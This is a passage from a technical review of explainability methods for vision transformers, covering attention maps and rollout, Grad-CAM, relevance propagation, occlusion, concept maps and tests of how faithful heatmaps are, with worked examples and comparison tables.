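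Final patch tokens can also disagree with the image-level output. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) scored each patch token for the correct class, as if it were [CLS], and compared the average scores of the object and the background. Among DINOv2 models with registers, the object scored higher in 97.9% of images for Base, 41.1% for Large and 96.8% for giant. In a Base-sized CLIP with 16-pixel patches, it scored higher in 2.0%.

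The giant model's high score is compatible with Lappe and Giese's results, because a patch token can match the class even if [CLS] did not get the class information from it. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that, for a simple classification task, the same small transformer can apply the best possible rule with infinitely many sets of weights. Some of these sets score the object higher than the background and others do the reverse, so accurate classification does not guarantee a meaningful map of patch scores.

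### In defence of attention maps

Researchers had a similar debate earlier about language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not match two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. They also found that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore could not explain that prediction.

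Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this does not rule out attention as an explanation. They argued that the weights a model used can still matter even if other weights would give the same answer. They proposed four tests for deciding when attention is informative. In one, they successfully trained models to reach similar predictions with different weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes this result as a sign that attention is not always faithful. It also notes that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention step. A ViT has many layers and heads, so an attention map from a single layer or head covers much less of the computation.

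The best argument for attention maps in vision models comes from Lappe and Giese's own results. They found no sign of a disconnect in Small or Base, and Base is widely used. A last-layer map of these models shows how [CLS] combines the final patch tokens, but not which image regions the content of those tokens came from. Faithfulness also matters less when people use the map only to find or outline an object, since they can check the result against the image.

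### Removing registers and early [CLS] tokens

Lappe and Giese propose building future models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. A single attention step at the end would then combine the patch tokens,

$$u=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_iv_i,$$

with no residual or register part. This would make the output a weighted sum of patch features by construction, but would not ensure that those features are local.

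Several existing models come close to this design. SimPool replaces [CLS] with one final attention step, and its maps located objects better. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) notes that SigLIP 2 also has no [CLS] token and pools its patch tokens with attention. But Qiu and colleagues found that some SigLIP 2 patch tokens did not describe their own locations, so leaving out [CLS] is not enough to keep patch features local.

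Experiments on [CLS] support the same conclusion. In tests by Marouani and colleagues, CaiT, which adds [CLS] late in the network, had no clear advantage in patch features. Ma and colleagues blocked attention from patches to [CLS] in OpenCLIP-Large, but this reduced high norms only slightly. Blocking also keeps [CLS] in every layer, so the residual can still dominate the output even if the patch tokens improve.

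Lappe and Giese recognise that patches could take over storing global information. They suggest training each patch token to resemble its neighbours, as *SINDER* (2024) did when fine-tuning DINOv2 to remove high-norm tokens. Such training might blur features at object boundaries, where neighbouring patches should differ.

Fesser and colleagues found that removing one kind of attention sink can increase another. They trained Large ViTs with gates that let each attention layer reduce its own output, which makes near-null sinks unnecessary. The near-null sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. When they also added a separate path for global information and a penalty on sharing it through attention, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image. This version had the best segmentation score on PASCAL VOC, 61.0 against 60.1 for the standard model, although they trained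 each version only once. The version with the path and penalty but no gates scored 52.7.

The separate path conflicts with Lappe and Giese's proposal because it gives the output a source other than the weighted patch features. If large models need such a path to perform well, enforcing the patch integration assumption could reduce their accuracy. Lappe and Giese did not train a model of the kind they propose. They call for comparing such a model with register models of matched complexity to measure any loss of accuracy.

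## Which spatial explanation methods carry over to transformers

Lappe and Giese's design is a proposal for future models. Explaining an existing transformer requires choosing among heatmap methods that make different assumptions about locality. Some methods treat tokens or attention weights as a map of the image, so they fail if tokens no longer correspond to their original image regions. Others trace the output back to the input, or change the input and measure the effect.

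### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional feature maps. To apply it to a ViT, implementers leave out [CLS] and any registers, treat each dimension of the token vectors as a channel, and put the results back on the patch grid. If $z_{ik}$ is dimension $k$ of patch token $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches, then

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_{ik}},\qquad L_i^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,z_{ik}\Big).$$

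For a Base ViT with 16-pixel patches, the 196 values $L_i^c$ form a 14 by 14 heatmap. The method assumes that token $i$ still describes patch $i$ and that each dimension has the same meaning at every position. Wall and colleagues point out that arranging the values in a grid is only a way to display them and does not imply that the network represents space this way.

If the classifier uses only the [CLS] token, the final patch tokens have no effect on the class score. Their gradients are zero, so the Grad-CAM weights $\alpha_k^c$ are all zero and the map at the output of the last block is empty. The last MLP and the normalisation before it process each token separately, so the gradient is zero at every patch position after the last attention step. The patch tokens last affect the score in that step, through the keys and values used to update [CLS].

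The software library pytorch-grad-cam therefore takes the tokens from the normalisation just before the last attention step, where their gradients are not zero. This produces a heatmap, but averaging the gradients discards information about attention. Consider a single head and treat its attention weights as fixed. Let $a_i$ be the attention that [CLS] gives to patch $i$, $v_i$ the patch's value vector after the output projection, and $g$ the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention output. Then

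$$\text{contribution of patch } i=a_i\,(v_i\cdot g),\qquad L_i^c=\bar a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot g),\qquad \bar a=\frac1N\sum_j a_j .$$

Grad-CAM replaces each patch's attention weight with the average. Suppose two patches both have $v_i\cdot g=2$, and [CLS] gives them weights of 0.5 and 0. They contribute 1 and 0 to the score, but Grad-CAM uses the average weight of 0.25 and assigns 0.5 to both. With several heads, the map still reflects how much each head matters, but not which patches each head attends to. Multiplying each token by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, avoids this error under the same simplification.

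Another solution is to weight the final patch tokens by the gradient of the class score with respect to [CLS]. At the output of the last block, ignoring the final normalisation, this gradient is the classifier's weight vector $w_c$. The map is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_c\cdot z_i)$, the class score each patch token would get if it were [CLS], with negative scores set to zero. Schaffer and colleagues' results for CLIP show that this map can be nearly the opposite of what a user expects.

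Implementers can also use an earlier block. Gradients reach its patch tokens through all the later attention steps, and those tokens have passed through fewer layers that mix them.

### What the audit of Grad-CAM papers found

Wall and colleagues collected 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, from two open-access repositories of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*. They list six places in a block from which a paper can take its features:

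- the normalised tokens before attention
- the attention weights
- the output of each head
- the normalised tokens before the MLP
- the output of the MLP
- the output of the block.

Researchers must also choose a layer and decide whether to use the gradients of the patch tokens or of [CLS]. With 12 layers, this already gives 144 combinations, although some produce blank maps. If the method works on separate heads, researchers can combine them before or after the ReLU, which also changes the map.

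For one photograph of a terrier, some combinations highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some maps looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than maps from the last layer. An author who tries several maps and publishes the most convincing one can therefore make a model appear to rely on the right object.

Few papers explained their choices. The table shows what each one offered as a basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer.

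| Basis given | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or explicit use of an earlier method for transformers | 26 | 15% |
| A citation of such a method, without saying whether the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| No citation | 13 | 7% |

These counts concern citations, so they are only an indirect measure of how many heatmaps a reader could reproduce. But the 26 papers in the second row contained just 13 distinct methods, and Wall and colleagues could not determine exactly which features five of those methods used. The omissions matter most for the 40 papers that used Grad-CAM for more than illustrating a result. Of these, 23 made it part of their method, for example to choose patches to mask, and 17 used it for quantitative analysis.

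### Last-layer attention and rollout

The simplest attention map sets $L_i=a_i$, using one head of the last layer or an average over all heads. It relies on the patch integration assumption, and reading it as a map of the image also requires each final token to describe its own patch. The map is the same for every class, so if a photograph contains a dog and a cat, it cannot show which patches support the label "dog".

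Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrices of a layer's heads, add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)} .$$

The heatmap is the [CLS] row of $R$. Suppose that in the first of two layers, patch A gives 0.3 of its attention to itself and 0.7 to patch B, while [CLS] attends only to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] gives all its attention to A, so a map of that layer alone shows nothing at B. Rollout assigns 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 to A and 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 to B, and the other 0.5 stays on [CLS].

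Rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly, in proportion to attention. It ignores the MLPs and the length and direction of the value vectors, so an attention sink that adds almost nothing can still get a high score. It also assumes that the residual connection supplies exactly half of each layer's output. If attention is uniform in all 12 layers, a patch keeps only $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, of its own content along the residual path. If the residual connection supplied 90% instead, the patch would keep 28%. Raghu and colleagues found that the strength of the residual connection varies with depth and differs between [CLS] and the patch tokens, so no fixed share fits every layer and token.

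The original evidence for rollout comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time to measure each word's importance. The rank correlation with these measurements was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. In a larger pretrained model for judging sentiment, they compared the two methods with input gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as describing how attention could pass information on, rather than how the tokens actually change.

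Like last-layer attention, rollout gives the same map for every class. It also needs attention between [CLS] and all patches in every layer, which windowed transformers such as Swin lack. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* still favours rollout for ordinary ViTs because it uses the attention matrices through which information reaches [CLS]. Unlike a last-layer map, rollout also includes information that passes from a patch to [CLS] through a register.

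### Gradient-weighted attention

To make attention maps specific to a class, many methods multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. A common form, averaged over $H$ heads, is

$$\bar A_c^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\odot A^{(l,h)}\right).$$

In the last layer, with $g$ defined as above, the gradient of the score with respect to $a_i$ is $v_i\cdot g$. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight gives $a_i(v_i\cdot g)$, which is the patch's contribution to the score if a small change in the attention output has a proportional effect. This corrects a serious fault of raw attention, because a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero is now assigned a contribution of zero.

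Gradient attention rollout combines gradient-weighted attention matrices across layers. *GMAR* (2025) instead uses gradients to weight whole attention heads before rollout. All these methods treat the rows and columns of an attention matrix as places in the image, so a last-layer map is misleading if the tokens already contain information from other patches. Combining layers reduces this problem but relies on rollout's assumptions about how information mixes between tokens.

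The ReLU also hides patches that count against the class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* keeps evidence both for and against it. In the paper's patch-removal test on ImageNet, an earlier gradient-based attention method, AGCAM, scored 0.37, almost as high as the paper's own method and well above rollout. On the paper's two-class test from PASCAL VOC, AGCAM scored 0.43 and rollout only 0.15, as one might expect, since rollout's map cannot distinguish between classes.

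### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. For a linear step $y_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j}\,R_j .$$

If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to an output of 3, and that output has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1, so the total stays the same. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents very large values when the output $y_j$ is close to zero.

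Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. For the softmax it uses a linear approximation. If one query's scores are $s_j$ and its attention weights are $A_j$, the rule simplifies to

$$R_{s_j}=s_j\Big(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

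The relevance then passes to the queries and keys, so the method also accounts for why a token attended where it did. The relevance continues through every layer to the input patches, and the method does not require the final tokens to describe their own regions. However, the equal split and the linear approximation are design choices. The softmax step does not preserve the total relevance, since the values assigned to the scores add up to zero when all scores are equal.

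The rules also depend on the architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) could apply AttnLRP to only one of its seven transformers, a standard Base ViT, because the published software has no suitable rules for the others. *HiLRP* reports that classic LRP did not run on any of the modern networks tested.

### Occlusion

If $p_c$ is the model's confidence in the class and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image with patch $i$ covered, occlusion gives the patch the score

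$$E_i=p_c(x)-p_c(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A method that compares only the network's inputs and outputs does not require its internal features to correspond to image regions. Registers, residual connections and mixing between tokens may carry the information in any way.

Covering one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 1 if either of two traffic lights is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Covering either light alone changes nothing, so both score zero. RISE, a related method, hides random parts of the image many times and scores each patch by the average confidence over the masks that leave it visible. If each light is independently visible half the time, a patch with a light scores 1 and an irrelevant patch scores 0.75, so RISE correctly identifies both lights.

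The result also depends on what replaces the hidden area. A grey square introduces edges and colours that may never have appeared in the training images. In a transformer, users can instead remove the hidden patches from the computation by blocking all attention to them.

Occlusion can also be slow. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it took 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.67 seconds for RISE and 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

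### Maps of learned concepts

Other methods map where a learned concept is active instead of explaining a class score. A sparse autoencoder approximates each token $z_i$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$z_i\approx\sum_k c_{ik}\,d_k,\qquad c_{ik}\ge 0,$$

and the map of concept $k$ shows $c_{ik}$ at each patch. People usually name the concept after whatever the image shows at the patches with the highest values. This assumes spatial correspondence, now for single concepts.

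Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found concepts that break this assumption. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts on DINOv2-Base with four registers, allowing about eight active concepts per token. To find the concepts that matter for classification, they combined each concept's average activity with its effect on a linear classifier.

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active across much of the image but not on the animal. It vanished when the animal was removed, so it was not a general background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They confirmed the dependence with RISE, using 8,000 masked images per explanation and measuring the concept's activity instead of a class score, and found that the most important region for that activity was the animal itself.

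The masking test shows that the concept depends on the rabbit, although a concept map of the photograph would highlight the surroundings. A reader who saw only the map might conclude that the model relies on the background. The test is strong evidence that a concept can be active away from the image region that causes it, which is consistent with global information spreading into background patches.

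Fel and colleagues also interpret the concept as a kind of logical statement that the object is present but not at this patch, though the evidence for that is weaker. The autoencoder keeps only a few concepts per token, so in patches that show the rabbit, stronger concepts for ears or fur could displace a general "rabbit" signal that is also present there. Allowing more active concepts per token would test whether this happens.

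Many concept maps are easier to interpret. The 50 concepts most important for segmentation all followed object outlines or other boundaries. But hundreds of others were active only in registers and reflected properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur, so they don't correspond to any location on the patch grid.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, estimated how often features in a Large CLIP model are most active away from the patches that cause them. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer and compared the most active patches with those that AttnLRP identified as the cause. Before layer 9, the few mismatches all involved features active only in [CLS]. At layer 22, about 14% of features were mismatched. One that they labelled "despair" peaked on a bare floor, but its cause was spilled pills elsewhere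 in the picture. The percentage depends on the researchers' own judgement and on AttnLRP being right.

A test of the attributions started with a blank image and restored patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by attribution brought the feature back faster than the patches where it was most active, and AttnLRP did better than the other attribution methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) applies the same method and reports a feature for the number three whose most active patches seem arbitrary.

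### How deletion and insertion tests work

A deletion test removes patches in order of importance according to the heatmap, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is good, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

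Suppose an image has four patches. Heatmap X ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and heatmap Y ranks them in reverse.

| Test | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, X | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

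Each area is the average height of the curve, with straight lines between the points. Heatmap X is better on both tests, but the tests use only the order of the patches. Two heatmaps that rank the patches in the same order therefore score the same, even if one gives patch 1 almost all the importance and the other spreads it nearly evenly.

### A test that removes one group at a time

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, that once a test has removed the top-ranked pixels, the image may be so damaged that later removals reveal little. In one ImageNet example, the model's confidence had collapsed after the first 30% of pixels were removed, even when the heatmap was random noise. Across their experiments, random heatmaps did better than some published methods on standard tests.

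Their measure, SaCo, sorts the pixels by importance and divides them into $K$ equal groups. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average value and restores it before testing the next. Let $s_i$ be the total importance of group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the drop in confidence when it is missing. For every pair with $s_i\ge s_j$, the measure adds $s_i-s_j$ if $\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j$ and subtracts it otherwise:

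$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\pm(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|} .$$

If three groups have importances of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the pairs give +3, +5 and −2, so $F=6/10=0.6$. A perfect ordering scores 1, and random heatmaps score 0 on average.

The table shows some of their results on ImageNet, averaged over three supervised ViTs.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
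| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution (relevance with attention gradients) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT, another attention-based method | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Basic LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With ten groups, last-layer attention scored 0.18. Adding gradients raised the score to 0.38, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. This supports the argument that attention weights need information about the values and the class. But the ranking of methods depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT scored below rollout with five groups, and with 20 it almost equalled the best method.

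Grad-CAM's low score does not apply to all its versions. Wu and colleagues followed an earlier implementation that, according to Wall and colleagues, uses the last layer's [CLS] attention as the feature map instead of the patch tokens. SaCo also struggles with redundant evidence, as occlusion does, because altering an important group of pixels may cause no drop when the rest of the image is intact.

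### How test design changes the ranking

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared explanation methods on a breast MRI classifier that uses DINOv3 to process each slice. The classifier sorted 116 test samples into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches: filling them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or blocking attention to them. A lower area under the deletion curve indicates a better explanation.

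| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The type of removal changed which of the best two methods came first, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. It mattered more for the comparison with random order. With black patches, HiResCAM looked no better than random, and even the best methods were barely ahead. With blocked attention, all three methods were clearly better than random. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans, so covering any patches probably disrupted the model.

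Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM here, although HiResCAM more accurately measures each token's contribution in the last attention step. That contribution differs from the effect of removing the token's patch from the input, because earlier layers have already mixed information across tokens.

The target class matters too. With blocked attention, last-layer attention and rollout scored 0.407 and 0.413, worse than the 0.336 of the two leading methods. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, so the maps no longer explained a particular class. Gradient attention rollout rose to 0.409 and Grad-CAM to 0.475. Much of the advantage seems to come from targeting a specific class, though the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, which could explain part of the change.

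The model classified only 57% of the test samples correctly, and the study covers one task and one architecture. A faithful explanation should reflect even a poor model's behaviour, but the ranking may differ for better models.

### Comparisons across architectures

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet images with object masks. The table gives results for the standard Base ViT. A hit means the heatmap's highest point lies in the box around the object. Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap after small changes to the image, so lower is better.

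| Method | Hits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 76% | 1.00 |
| RISE | 73% | 0.19 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49% | 17.18 |

Rollout located objects hardly better than chance, since a random point hits the object's box 61% of the time. Its high stability is no advantage, because its maps are nearly flat and have little to change. The instability of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, probably arises because the method divides by a combination of higher derivatives that can approach zero under global attention.

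Scoring Grad-CAM against bounding boxes exaggerates its success. Only 56% of its heat fell within the exact object masks, although this was still far above the 18% expected by chance.

Method rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so success on a ResNet is a poor guide to success on a transformer. Grad-CAM did particularly badly on EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute and has no softmax. *HiLRP* also found this and attributes it to the lack of a final spatial feature map. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT does have a 7 by 7 map, but its values varied much less across the image than those in Swin's map. They suspect that global mixing has blurred it.

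These tests measure localisation. The benchmark's main test of faithfulness, faithfulness correlation, was uninformative. It changes random sets of pixels and compares the effect on the output with the pixels' importance in the heatmap. All average scores lay between −0.07 and 0.09. With 20 trials per image, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}\approx0.23$, and the scores for single images varied by about that much. Each trial also changed only 224 values, which may be too few to affect the output. *HiLRP* found the same lack of separation between scores and suggests that the output of models robust to masking barely changes when part of the image is removed.

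### Choosing a method and checking it

No method is best for every purpose, because the maps answer different questions.

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the image does this prediction depend on? | Occlusion or RISE, with blocked attention if possible | Redundant evidence can make single patches look unimportant |
| Which patches support this class, if many images need a quick answer? | Gradient-weighted attention over several layers, or AttnLRP on a standard ViT | Both rely on approximations, so test a sample by removing patches |
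| Which final patch tokens does [CLS] attend to? | Last-layer attention | The output may come mainly from registers or the residual |
| By what routes could attention have carried information to [CLS]? | Attention rollout | It is the same for every class and ignores the values |
| What makes a learned concept active? | RISE or AttnLRP applied to the concept's activity | The map of where it is active may point elsewhere |
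| Where is the object? | Any map that matches object masks well | A good match does not show what the classifier used |

Grad-CAM on patch tokens can give a quick class-specific map, and it did well on breast MRI. An author who uses it should state the layer, features, target score, and source of the gradients, and explain how the method combines tokens and heads.

Users should first check how the model produces its output. If it classifies from [CLS] alone, the gradients at the last block's output patch tokens are zero, so any map built from those tokens needs weights from another source. Users should also check the heatmap's values before rescaling them to 0–1, because rescaling can make negligible differences look like strong highlights.

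The next check is to remove the highlighted patches from a few dozen images and compare the drop in the model's confidence with the drop from removing the same number of random patches. Blocking attention to the patches is better than painting over them, and repeating the test with a second removal method shows whether the result depends on how the patches are removed. If removing the highlighted patches lowers confidence no more than removing random ones, the heatmap should not be taken as evidence of what the model used.
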